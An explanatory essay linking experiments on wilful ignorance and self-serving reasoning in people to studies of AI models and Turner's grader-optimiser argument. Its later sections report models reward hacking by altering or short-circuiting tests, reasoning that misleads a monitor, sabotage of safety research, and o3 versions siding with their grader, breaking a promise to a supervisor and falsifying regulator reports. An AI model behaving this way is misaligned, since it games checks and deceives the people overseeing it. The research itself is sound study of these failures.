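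Other people can also take away an excuse by volunteering the facts. In *Spoiling the party* (2025), Mol, Soraperra and van der Weele let a sender pay a small cost to tell a receiver that a tempting option harms somebody else. Senders were much more likely to do so if they would have wanted the information themselves. The researchers infer that people will rarely speak up on subjects that most would rather not think about, such as meat.

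Grossman and Hua report that third parties who can provide information or punish affect wilful ignorance even when it is uncertain whether the decider will be exposed. But in their 2025 experiment with Lind and Nyborg, an informer did not always deter participants from trying to avoid the information. Since the informer might reveal it anyway, participants who persisted may have cared more about not having asked than about staying ignorant. They may equally have paid no attention to the informer.

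### Do people decide in advance that everyone does it?

In *I Didn't Know Either*, Hua (2025) tested whether people who are about to avoid the facts convince themselves that others avoid them too, a convenient belief. The study used the hidden-information game with 1,020 online participants. Before playing, they predicted what share of earlier participants had looked at the other person's payoffs, and earned a bonus for an accurate prediction. Half knew from the start that they would soon make the same decision. The other half thought they were only predicting what others had done, and learned their role later.

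People preparing an excuse should predict more ignorance if they know their own turn is coming. Hua found no difference between participants who knew this and those who didn't, either in their average prediction (p = 0.75) or in the spread of predictions.

Next, some participants learned what share of people had stayed ignorant in an earlier study. The figure was 10%, 30% or 70%, and each was accurate because Hua drew them from different experiments. Participants who saw the 70% figure avoided the information 8 to 12 percentage points more often than those who saw the lower ones. Most participants, however, expected others to look, and they were not significantly more likely to avoid the information after learning that 70% of others had, so they largely did not use other people's ignorance as an excuse.

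Without any feedback, 63% of those who thought at least half of the others had avoided the information avoided it themselves, compared with 22% of everyone else. Knowing their own role didn't change what people predicted, so it is more likely that they judged others by themselves, or acted on a lenient view of what people owe each other, than that they were making excuses.

Two features of the experiment left little room for self-serving beliefs. The hidden payoffs already gave participants an excuse, and people may bend a belief only as far as they have to. Avoidance was also unusually low. Without any feedback, 32% of participants stayed ignorant, whereas the share has exceeded 60% in similar online samples.

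Asking people to predict what others do may itself have made them think about what they ought to do. In *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design*, Hua (2025) proposes a follow-up experiment to test this by asking for the prediction before the decision, after it, or not at all. The experiment would also cover excuses people make up after acting. An early version of Hua's first paper had concluded that participants didn't bend their beliefs after choosing either. Hua removed that claim from the summary of the revised version, explaining that behaviour had changed too little for a proper test.

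Hua's result and the advice experiments are compatible. An adviser's opinion of the urn bears directly on whether her recommendation is wrong, and the ball is her only evidence, so a little inattention to it can make a difference. What other people did in an earlier session bears less directly on what a decider owes a stranger, and she can keep her money without having any view on what they did.

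### Blinding oneself to stay honest or kind

Advisers who chose to see the ball first wanted to make their later judgment harder to bend. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call this choice moral commitment. Those who got their choice were 9 percentage points less likely to give the advice that paid them than advisers who also asked to see the ball first but were shown the commission first (p = 0.002).

Among advisers who chose the ball first, 41% of the general online participants and 53% of the professionals said that they wanted to limit bias. One wanted not to be "tempted to make a decision out of greed". Since about half of all advisers chose that order, roughly 18% of all the online participants and 29% of all the professionals predicted that their judgment would be biased and took a step to prevent it. There are no comparable statements from the advisers who chose the commission first, so the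 experimenters had to infer their motive.

A later task let advisers make a stronger commitment, to learn which product paid them only after they had given their advice. About 55% of those who had earlier chosen to see the ball first took this option, compared with just under a third of those who had chosen to see the commission first. The two choices went together more often than expected by chance, but nearly half of the people who seemed to want protection turned down the stronger form of it. Some people may also have chosen to see the ball first just because it seemed a sensible order in which to read the information.

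Ignorance can help people to be kind as well as honest. Grossman and Hua cite experiments by Moradi and by Kandul and Ritov on ignorance as a commitment to the generous option. Such a commitment would make little sense in the standard hidden-information game, where a decider who doesn't look can't expect to help the other person by giving up a dollar.

Not knowing what generosity will *cost* is more useful. If a person doesn't know whether helping will cost her one dollar or ten, she can't be tempted to change her mind because it costs ten. Grossman and Hua compare this to cooperating without looking, as when a friend says yes to a favour before asking what it is.

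Grossman and Hua describe this kind of ignorance as rare and fragile, often disappearing after small changes in framing or incentives. The advisers' demand for commitment was much more common, perhaps because they had to give up less. Advisers who saw the ball first lost no information, only the chance to see the commission before it. Few people would be embarrassed to say that an adviser should study a product before thinking about her fee.

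Outside the laboratory, support for blinding seems to depend on who would lose from it. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cite Fath, Larrick and Soll (2022), where 91% of participants in a mock hiring task chose to hide potentially biasing details about the candidates, although few organisations have such a policy. They also cite surveys in which most academic reviewers favour hiding authors' names. When authors can choose, few ask to have their names hidden, and those at prestigious institutions, whose names may help them, ask least often.

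## Do AI models avoid inconvenient information or make excuses to themselves?

Advisers who ask to see the evidence before they learn their commission expect the commission to bias their judgment. Researchers have begun to test whether something similar happens in language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which companies now also use to carry out tasks. Some experiments offer a model facts that might be inconvenient to have. Others look for excuses in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

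### Offering a model a safety report

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, took a prediction from research on moral wiggle room. If models avoid information as people do, they should seek a fact less often when knowing it would oblige them to act on it.

Tafveez's SAFE benchmark has 900 scenarios in which the model plays a professional who must decide whether to launch an AI system, such as one that sorts emergency patients or detects fraud. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. Before launching, the model can inspect evidence about the system's safety or skip it. Inspecting reveals a problem, and the model can then halt, launch anyway or launch with a partial fix.

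The scenarios combine five professional settings with three probabilities that an inspection will reveal a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), four levels of severity, five costs of inspecting and three ways of presenting the evidence. Each of four models responded to every scenario five times. When the prompt offered a named report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 inspected it 68% of the time and the older o3 48%.

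Severity made the most difference. When past problems had been negligible, o3 inspected 15% of the time, compared with 89% when they had been severe. A model looking for an excuse should inspect less when past problems had been severe, because a severe problem creates the strongest duty to halt. But the result also fits self-interest, because a severe problem seems more likely to cause a failure and lose the model 150 points.

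### The cost of looking and the duty to act

A model may skip the evidence to save points or to avoid having to act on it. To separate these explanations, Tafveez ran 50 scenarios in six versions. Inspecting the evidence was either free or cost 60 points, and each option was combined with one of three instructions. The prompt told the model that it could use what it found as it liked, that it would have to fix any problem before launch, or that it would have to fix any problem and this might delay or cancel the project.

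The table shows how often each model inspected the evidence in three of the six versions.

| Version | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, duty that might cancel the project | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |

The 60-point deduction for inspecting caused most of the avoidance, and declining to inspect can be sensible when the deduction is that large. The prompts don't give the chance that a hidden problem will cause a failure, but suppose that it always does and that the model would halt if it knew about the problem. Inspecting then saves 150 points, before the deduction, whenever there is a problem. On average, it saves 15 points if the chance of a problem is 10%, 60 points if it is 40% and 105 points if it is 70%. A model that aimed only to maximize its points would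 therefore often skip the inspection, even without any motive to remain ignorant.

The duty to act had a smaller effect, sometimes opposite to the one predicted. When inspecting cost 60 points, adding a duty that might lead to the project being cancelled raised the inspection rate from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus 4.8. Tafveez suggests that mentioning obligations may make the inspection look like a required procedure.

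The partial exception is o3, which came closest to wilful ignorance. It turned down free information 60% of the time when a finding might cancel the project. When the prompt kept the duty but didn't mention cancellation, o3 inspected 86% of the time, so most of the drop in inspections came from the threat to its 100 points. But o3 may not have been making excuses. The scenario enforces the duty, so a model that doesn't look keeps a chance of points it might otherwise lose, much like the firm in Rabin's example that avoids testing its products.

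### Stated reasons and actual reasons

The models also explained each decision in a few sentences, and another language model sorted these explanations into categories. It classed none of the reasons for skipping as strategic ignorance, which applied only if the deciding model treated not knowing as useful in itself. In nearly all the reasons, the models weighed costs against benefits.

This is weak evidence about motives. A model that avoided a fact for the sake of an excuse might not say so, and people seldom do either. The explanations also left out details that affected the decisions. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the evidence and changed one detail at a time. Presenting vague background records as a report that might exist reversed between 48% and 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but the new explanations often didn't mention that detail. When the probability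 of problems was raised, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

Models could also make excuses after learning of a problem. When they launched anyway, the sorting model classed 98 to 99% of their explanations as rationalisation, but it gave this label to any argument that a problem was minor, even when the problem was a harmless documentation mistake. When Tafveez replaced the finding with one that was harder to fix, every model halted in every case tested, whereas a model determined to launch would have looked for another excuse.

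SAFE is also a lenient test of wiggle room, because looking can benefit the model itself. The model loses 150 points if a launch fails, so it has reason to look even if it has no concern for patients or customers, whereas deciders in the hidden-information game gain nothing by clicking. The SAFE prompt also makes the model choose explicitly between inspecting and skipping, and a similar forced choice cut ignorance among Exley and Kessler's participants from 65% to 21%. All four models always looked when the evidence was free and created no duty, while 45% of people stay ignorant in the usual game, but these differences between the tests make the models' result less impressive than that comparison suggests.

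The points have no value outside the prompt, and the models are told in each scenario that there is evidence to inspect, which often doesn't happen in real work. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the rates describe these four models rather than current ones.

### Justifying a trained habit

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied what a model writes when its instructions conflict with its training. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with reinforcement learning, which makes some answers more common by rewarding them. They rewarded one version for complying with harmful requests. Others learned to recommend a particular option when the choice was between a risky and a safe gamble, or between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later.

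Howe and Carroll then gave each version a list of principles telling it to do the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the models broke the principles more and more often, and their written reasoning increasingly distorted the principles to justify this. One model wrote that a racist essay would do good because it would "get people angry, thus raising awareness". Another, whose principles favoured long-term value, chose a smaller immediate payoff over a larger later one and wrote of the larger one, "I may not even need it in a year".

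A larger model scored how motivated each piece of reasoning was, meaning how far it worked towards a conclusion fixed in advance. One of the researchers independently scored 50 examples, and 46 of those scores were within one point of the model's on a five-point scale.

The reasoning also misled a monitor, a second copy of the small model that checked whether answers followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, the monitor caught the violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer when it could also read the reasoning. A larger monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

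Part of the effect may come from the prompts. In the tasks about gambles and payoffs, Howe and Carroll asked the model for the answer it thought was right before asking it to work through the principles, an order that invites it to defend its first answer. When they just told the models to follow the principles, the models complied more, but compliance still fell during training in most tasks. The study used one small model and ran each experiment once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

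Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't record how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can be both motivated and faithful, in which case the model's thinking is itself biased, like that of a person who has talked herself into something. Unfaithful reasoning may mislead only the people or monitors who read it. Howe and Carroll's experiment doesn't establish which of these happened.

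Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured answer A. Some models switched to the hinted answer and then wrote reasoning for it that never mentioned the hint. The researchers trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to detect these cases. Its predictions of whether a model would switch, made before the model wrote any reasoning, were about as accurate as those of another language model that had read the complete reasoning.

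In these cases, the written reasoning probably didn't decide the answer, and the model didn't have to deceive itself before following the hint. Garcia and colleagues raised the same doubt about the dictators who judged an unfair choice favourably only after making it. But a predictable answer doesn't show that the reasoning had no influence. An adviser's commission also helps to predict her recommendation, and she may still have to persuade herself before making it.

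### Permission to take a shortcut

Companies often train models on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. A model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before they run. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned such shortcuts also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging AI safety research.

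Telling the model during training that the shortcut was acceptable prevented most of this. The model still took the shortcut, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, according to Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*. This method is called inoculation prompting, a name proposed by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. When the model was told *not* to take shortcuts, it learned them later but ended up more misaligned, as Jose (2026) recounts in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*.

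Permission may change how the model classifies its own act. On this reading, a model that cheats against instructions learns to be the kind of model that cheats, but with permission it is only doing what its trainers asked. Jose describes the aim as getting the model to treat the behaviour as "benign-in-context" rather than as a sign of general misalignment. This resembles self-signalling in people, with the permission serving as the excuse.

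Some evidence fits this reading. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that strongly invited the bad behaviour reduced wider misbehaviour from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Inviting prompts also worked better than placebo prompts, so the meaning of the words matters. Jose found that simple permission to "reward hack" did little against more realistic shortcuts, and that only a prompt describing them in detail worked. His explanation is that the model must recognise which behaviour the prompt covers.

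### Rival explanations

The prompt doesn't have to excuse anything. Jose notes that "You are a malicious evil assistant" also worked in simple experiments, and it is hard to see how that would persuade a model that its act was innocent. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, argue that if a model already cheats when told to, training doesn't have to change it as much to produce cheating. In support, they found that the prompts that produced the most cheating in the untrained model tended to protect it best.

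Riché and colleagues tested this idea with a removable set of extra weights instead of a prompt. They trained the weights to produce the bad behaviour, attached them while the model learned from mixed examples, and then removed them. The weights contain no statement that the behaviour is acceptable. Across nine experiments, this method held back the bad behaviour at least as well on average as prompts did, although the estimates are imprecise.

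Alternatively, the model may learn to misbehave only when it sees the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant sentences sometimes suppressed a trait too. In one experiment on insecure code, an irrelevant prompt significantly reduced wider misbehaviour. Irrelevant prompts didn't do this in other experiments, and each result came from a single training run, so this explanation accounts for some of the effect of inoculation prompting but probably not all of it.

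Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a related problem in models trained with a permission prompt. The models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the old one, even if it had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports something similar for an invented word that marked where bad behaviour was allowed. Negating the sentence that contained the word often still brought the behaviour back. If the models had understood the behaviour as permitted, withdrawing the permission should have stopped it.

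Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) came closest to testing the first reading directly. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. As at Anthropic, the model trained with prompts that permitted cheating learned to cheat but was hardly more misaligned than models that had never learned to.

They then tried to give the model a favourable view of cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in tests. Afterwards it defended this view in debate and approved more of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat without a permission prompt, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without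 the documents (p = 0.008).

If a model's opinion of its act determined what it learned from the act, these documents should have protected it. Jose and Stastny reply that the documents may have changed only what the model says. Training on documents did work when the documents linked cheating to something new, a preference for judging acts by their consequences. Jose and Stastny think it failed here because it had to undo an older link between cheating and bad character. Either way, a model's stated approval of its own conduct is a poor guide to how that conduct will affect it.

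Permission prompts had no clear benefit in the one model that Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested with them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the researchers, working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with openly available models. Their models learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour followed inconsistently.

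The evidence for the rival explanations comes mostly from supervised training, in which a model imitates examples that someone else supplies. Anthropic's models instead learned from their own attempts, and how a model classifies an act may matter more when the model itself performed it. Dubiński and colleagues found that hidden misbehaviour was weaker, but still present, when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning.

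### Whose judgment does the model exploit?

A model that ends a program before the tests run exploits a flaw in its trainers' tests, not in its own judgment. It may be turning into what alignment researchers call a grader-optimiser, an agent that aims for a high score from an evaluator rather than for what the evaluator is meant to measure. The monitor that Howe and Carroll's models misled was a separate program. In inoculation prompting, the trainers supply the excuse, so the model doesn't search for one.

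To show that a model exploits its own judgment, researchers would first have to show that it has a standard. They could ask it to judge an act by another model when nothing depends on the verdict, and then to judge the same act when it would itself be rewarded for acting that way. If its second judgment were more lenient, that would parallel the behavior of Exley's students, who exaggerated a charity's risk only when their own money was at stake.

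Leniency alone would show that a model is biased, but not that it deliberately influences its own judgment. A stronger test would let the model choose the conditions under which it judges, as Saccardo and Serra-Garcia did with advisers. For example, it could choose whether to read the evidence against a plan before or after learning what the plan would earn, with a small price on one of the orders. If it paid for the order that made its later verdict more lenient, and withdrew that verdict when it saw the two judgments side by side, it would meet the same conditions a person must meet to count as exploiting their own moral judgment.

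Researchers would also need to rule out that the model was writing for an audience. Classifiers like Mirtaheri and Belkin's could help if they can detect when a model internally represents an act as a violation while its reasoning approves of it, since that reasoning would mislead its readers but not the model.

Howe and Carroll's models might fail even the first test, because they were given their principles in the prompt, after training had rewarded the opposite. If such a model also approves of another model's harmful answers when it has nothing to gain, training has changed its standard, and it is not evading a stricter judgment of its own.

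## Do these findings refute the claim that agents need not exploit their own judgments?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in three essays in 2022 that an agent can pursue a goal competently without looking for plans that fool its own evaluation, and he offered people as an example. Some advisers in the experiments on moral wiggle room look like counterexamples, because they paid for conditions that would make it easier to bias their own judgment. Whether they refute his claim depends on exactly what he claimed and what those advisers wanted.

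### Turner's argument

Turner starts from a common proposal for building a safe AI system. One part, the actor, suggests plans, and another part, the grader, scores them. If the designers want diamonds, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the designers train the actor to find plans with high scores. Turner reserves the term grader-optimiser for an actor that cares mainly or only about the score. His argument runs as follows:

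1. Any grader that people can build makes mistakes, and it will score some plans far higher than they deserve.
2. An agent that wants a high score has a reason to look for those plans, because a mistake in its favour is worth as much to it as a real success.
3. An agent that wants the thing itself has no such reason, because a plan that only seems to produce diamonds doesn't produce any.
4. Agents of this second kind can exist, and people are examples.
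5. Exploiting a grader is therefore a result of aiming at scores, and capable agents need not do it.

The first two steps build on the optimiser's curse, which is that the highest-scoring option tends to have an inflated score. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors are random and follow a bell curve. On average, the best-looking of two plans then scores about 0.6 standard deviations too high, the best of ten about 1.5 and the best of a thousand about 3.2. This happens even when nobody is trying to cheat. A grader-optimiser can do much worse damage, because it can study the grader and find what confuses it. Turner was about 95% sure that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor as intelligent as the grader.

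He illustrates the difference between the two kinds of agent with a mother whose son has been neglecting school. She can make him care about working hard, or she can make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. At first, both versions of the boy do their homework. Then the boy who cares about her verdict notices that she is attracted to the gym teacher, and that she thinks slightly better of plans that keep her son near him. As the boy gets cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in her judgment. Eventually he works out that if he scribbles certain signs on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle, the mother he imagines will give him ten million points instead of her usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to use this trick, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

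Turner accepts that the second boy can make mistakes. For example, he agreed with a correspondent that the boy might read about brain surgery, decide that it would cure his distraction and ask a friend to operate. But the boy would have made this error by accident, whereas the first boy looks for errors.

A reader restated the third step more formally. Let *U* be what the agent really cares about and *E* its rough estimate of *U*. The agent can use *E* to judge the plan "search an enormous number of plans and carry out whichever has the highest *E*". If it knows that *E* is fallible, it will expect the winning plan to have a high *E* by mistake and a low *U*. The search therefore scores low on *E*, and the agent rejects it by its own standard. Turner doubts that people have anything like an ideal *U* inside them, but he reaches the same conclusion. He sees choosing what to think about next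 as a decision like any other, and thinks an agent that understands how it could be misled will avoid whatever would mislead it.

People who compare plans and choose the one they like best are not grader-optimisers in Turner's sense. If Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he has used a grader, but he wants to have fun. He would be a grader-optimiser if he wanted to find the plan he would rate as most fun, whether or not anybody enjoyed it.

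### What the critics answered

In the comment threads, one critic asked how the mother would get her son to care about hard work. She has to reward him for something, and she may reward the wrong thing. He might come to value difficulty, keep enrolling in harder courses and get worse marks. Similarly, if trainers once mistook a picture of a diamond for a diamond, their AI system could learn to want pictures. Such an agent never fools itself, but the designers still don't get what they wanted. The critic complained that Turner had described what goes wrong with one design but not with the other.

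Turner replied that values don't have to be exact. He thinks of a liking for sweets as thousands of small habits, and a person who loses a few still likes sweets. A grader can't tolerate even one serious flaw, because an agent that hunts for flaws needs only one. The critic agreed that a few missing habits do no harm, but worried about a value aimed at the wrong thing, since the agent will pursue it with all its ability.

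Another reader defended Turner by separating how an agent thinks from how its designers get it to think that way. Designers may fail to instil the aim they want in either kind of agent, but only a grader-optimiser looks for its grader's mistakes. This defence is fair, but it supports only the narrower claim that an agent with the right values would not exploit its own judgment. It leaves open how often training or upbringing produces such an agent.

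A different critic pointed out that the agent itself decides what counts as an error. Suppose a system's idea of a diamond is slightly broader than its programmer's, and it finds an easy way to make things that only it would classify as diamonds. The programmer sees a loophole, but by the system's own standard it has found a good method. The conflict that remains is between the system and the programmer.

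In the first critic's example, the problem arises within the agent. A diamond-maker finds it can save energy by letting in some impurities, so it has to decide how impure a diamond can be. In looking for savings, it also looks for weak points in its own idea of a diamond. Turner's defender answered that an agent devoted to diamonds would foresee where a series of small concessions leads and refuse to make them.

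Moral standards have vague boundaries too. People who feel bound to be fair only when they know of the harm don't evade their own standard by staying ignorant, so evidence against Turner has to come from people who do evade their own standards.

### The case against people as an example

No experiment on people could show that every capable agent must exploit its own judgment. An experiment could still show that Turner chose a bad example, or that he was wrong to claim that intelligent people, whatever else they value, tend to want to avoid plans that exploit flaws in their evaluation.

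The adviser experiment is the strongest evidence against the claim. About 41% of advisers chose to pay 5 cents to learn their commission before they saw the evidence. Among those who wanted this order, getting it made self-serving advice about 10 percentage points more common. If the effect was the same size among those who paid, the order changed the advice of about four in every hundred advisers. Leaving out the 13% who paid for the same order when the commission was only one cent, and who were probably curious, lowers this to about three.

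That is a small effect on advice. But the 41% matter more than the three or four for Turner's claim about what people want, because they paid for a condition that he expects thoughtful people to avoid.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia designed their experiment to find out whether people who foresee that they may distort their beliefs try to prevent it or make it easier, not to test this dispute. Turner is concerned with agents that search through enormous numbers of plans, whereas the advisers had only two options. The experiment can show whether people tend to take or avoid an available chance to distort their judgment, but not how hard they would look for one.

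### Do these people value feeling moral?

A defender of Turner could answer that the advisers who paid for flexibility wanted to feel moral more than they wanted to act morally. Turner gives the similar example of Bill, who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and studies psychology and neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. Turner classes Bill as a grader-optimiser. Bill is no problem for the third step of the argument, because he doesn't value diamonds.

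Some people do resemble Bill, such as the selfish participants who paid to keep a donation envelope closed. Grossman and van der Weele's model of self-image also allows for this motive, because in it the same person can care about both the outcome and the verdict.

This answer preserves the third step but gives up much of the fourth. Few people care only about the verdict, so few are grader-optimisers by Turner's definition. But a person can exploit her own judgment without being as single-minded as Bill, as long as she cares enough about the verdict to pay 5 cents for a better one.

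The answer could also become unfalsifiable. If we say that anyone who exploits her judgment must have valued the verdict, and that anyone who doesn't must have valued the outcome, then no behaviour could count against Turner. His third step would mean only that people who don't want a flattering verdict don't seek one. To avoid this, we need evidence of what a person values that is independent of the behaviour we are trying to explain.

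The envelope experiment provides a little evidence that people exploit their own moral judgment, because selfish participants seemed willing to pay more for ignorance once they heard that most people disapproved of it. Somebody who cared only about her money, or only about the charity, would have had no reason to pay more.

We have no comparable evidence for the advisers. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia measured how selfish the advisers were in a separate task, but not how much they wanted to think well of themselves. The researchers left self-image out of their model for simplicity, and the model still predicts that some advisers will pay to see the commission first. So we can't infer from the payment that an adviser cared about the verdict.

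The answer is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that the person would object if she saw how she had passed her own test. One critic defended Bill by arguing that wanting to believe something is a coherent aim, and that only an outsider would tell him to make real diamonds. A person who openly valued feeling moral might likewise see nothing wrong with her method. But she would face a practical problem that doesn't arise with most pleasures, since it is hard to feel moral while thinking about the trick that produced the feeling.

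### Does one motive work around another?

Turner made a rough guess at how people come to reason in their own favour. He imagines someone who likes luxury and also wants to help others. Her liking for luxury leads her to think of buying a golden laptop, and also that buying one would stimulate the economy, which appeals to her wish to help. Neither motive deceives itself, but her liking for luxury circumvents her wish to help others.

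A forum contributor similarly argues in *Why Motivated Reasoning?* that motivated reasoning is mainly about fooling oneself, or at least a part of oneself, since people do it when nobody else is involved and even when it harms them. These are everyday examples, not measurements, and people who are alone may still reason as they would in front of others. But if the self-deception does harm, it is unlikely to be a plan the whole person would approve.

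The two-selves model that Saccardo and Serra-Garcia use for their advisers has the same structure. Suppose the commission is 15 cents, and giving bad advice has a moral cost of 10 cents for the earlier self and 20 cents for the later one. If both know the advice is bad, the earlier self would gain 5 cents from giving it, but the later self would lose 5 cents and refuse. If the later self has lost track of the evidence and thinks there is only a 60% chance that the advice is bad, her expected moral cost falls to 12 cents, and she gives it. The earlier self therefore profits from the later one's ignorance, even though neither wants a flattering verdict.

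Of the possible answers on Turner's behalf, this one fits the adviser experiment best. It explains why people would pay for a condition that biases them, and it agrees with his view that a value does not try to fool itself. But it doesn't make people a reassuring example, because an AI system with several motives that could conflict might also exploit some of its own judgments, even if none of those motives was aimed at a score.

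Turner expects the problem to disappear in sufficiently intelligent agents, because their motives could bargain instead of tricking each other. The advisers' model gives some reason to doubt this, because in it self-knowledge can increase exploitation as well as prevent it. An adviser who doesn't foresee how the order of information will affect her attention has no preference between the orders and won't pay for either. Only advisers who foresee this effect will pay, and the selfish ones pay for the order that lets them neglect the evidence.

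This doesn't refute Turner, because in the model the earlier self simply moves first, which leaves no room for a bargain. A bargain would require the stricter motive to have some influence on the choice of order, and in real people it may. Advisers who said they worked in finance, insurance or law chose the commission first somewhat less often than others did. Experience with conflicts of interest may have made them more careful, or they may have known which choice looks more professional.

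Other readers questioned whether ordinary people are a good guide to very capable agents. One pointed out that people already have the kind of values Turner recommends and are still unsafe, because any search for ideas turns up some dangerous ones, and people often fall for them. In a thread titled *Values steer optimization; they are not optimized against*, a commenter argued that highly reflective people work out what each motive is for and actively pursue that, instead of waiting for their motives to prompt them.

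If the commenter is right, such people are less like the bundles of habits that Turner describes, but it doesn't follow that they exploit their own judgment more. A shopper who works out that she wants garment workers to be treated well, and makes that a goal, has even less to gain from not knowing how the factory treats them.

### Paying to stay honest

About 30% of advisers paid to see the evidence before they saw the commission. Turner describes a closely similar case. On the hard-working boy's first day at school, his friends are talking about a video game. He foresees that if he stays he will daydream through his maths lesson, so he leaves, on the pretext of asking a classmate about the homework. Like the advisers, he expects a temptation and acts in advance to weaken its effect on him.

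The advisers' explanations support the comparison. About half of those who chose to see the evidence first said they wanted to limit bias, compared with only 5% of the general online participants and 7% of the professionals among those who chose to see the commission first. Only about one comment in ten expressed indifference between the two orders.

These advisers are good evidence that some people behave as Turner says reflective agents do, but they don't show that reflection leads everyone to behave that way. When people had to pay for the order they preferred, more paid to see the commission first than to see the evidence first.

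Turner could reply that both groups fit his prediction. He expects agents to protect whatever values they have at the time, moral or not. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia note that some people may fear being too generous. An adviser who learns about the commission first for that reason is a selfish counterpart of the boy who walks away from his friends. She never thought she owed the client honest advice, so she isn't evading a standard.

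This reply can't apply to everyone who paid to see the commission first. If they were all only protecting a selfish aim, they should have been much more selfish than the others in the separate task, but they were only slightly more selfish. Many of them therefore probably had about as many scruples as the people who chose the other order. However, a noisy measure of selfishness could hide a larger difference, and the researchers didn't ask the advisers, before they chose, whether they thought it wrong to recommend the worse product.

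These findings don't refute Turner's claim that agents *need not* exploit their own judgments, since some people take trouble not to. But his use of people as an example is much weaker. Not all thoughtful people want an unbiased judgment, and some who don't want one seem to have moral standards that the bias helps them get around.

### What training by a grader produced

Turner distinguishes between using grades to train an agent and creating an agent that wants good grades. A trainer might reward an AI system each time it picks up a diamond, and the system might come to want diamonds without caring about rewards. In the comments, he added that he didn't expect developers to end up with grader-optimisers. His critics were less sure that training would instil the intended aim.

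Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied how far a model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward, a tendency they call reward-seeking. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a real training run that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

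This is hard to observe, because a model trying to please its grader and a model trying to do what its developers intend behave the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Stating a different preference in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

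The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, about which code style different parties preferred. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. Both styles work equally well, so neither choice is a mistake.

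Let *R*₁ be the share of answers that use a given style when the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and *R*₂ the share when the preferences are the other way round. The researchers calculate

Δ = ln[*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)]

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. They set the grader against the other party because, in early trials, models that learned what one party wanted tended to assume the others wanted it too.

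They checked the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, so the method may miss a weak loyalty to users.

During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. This was true whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law, which the researchers included as a control. When they set the other parties against each other, the gaps changed much less. The rise in siding with the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two.

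Højmark and colleagues then studied a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
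| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the same formula, Δ is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version broke promises about as often before it was trained on the documents, so they didn't teach it to do that. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, where the only way to finish the task was to falsify reports to a regulator.

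Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks in which they learned to alter the tests that checked their work. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

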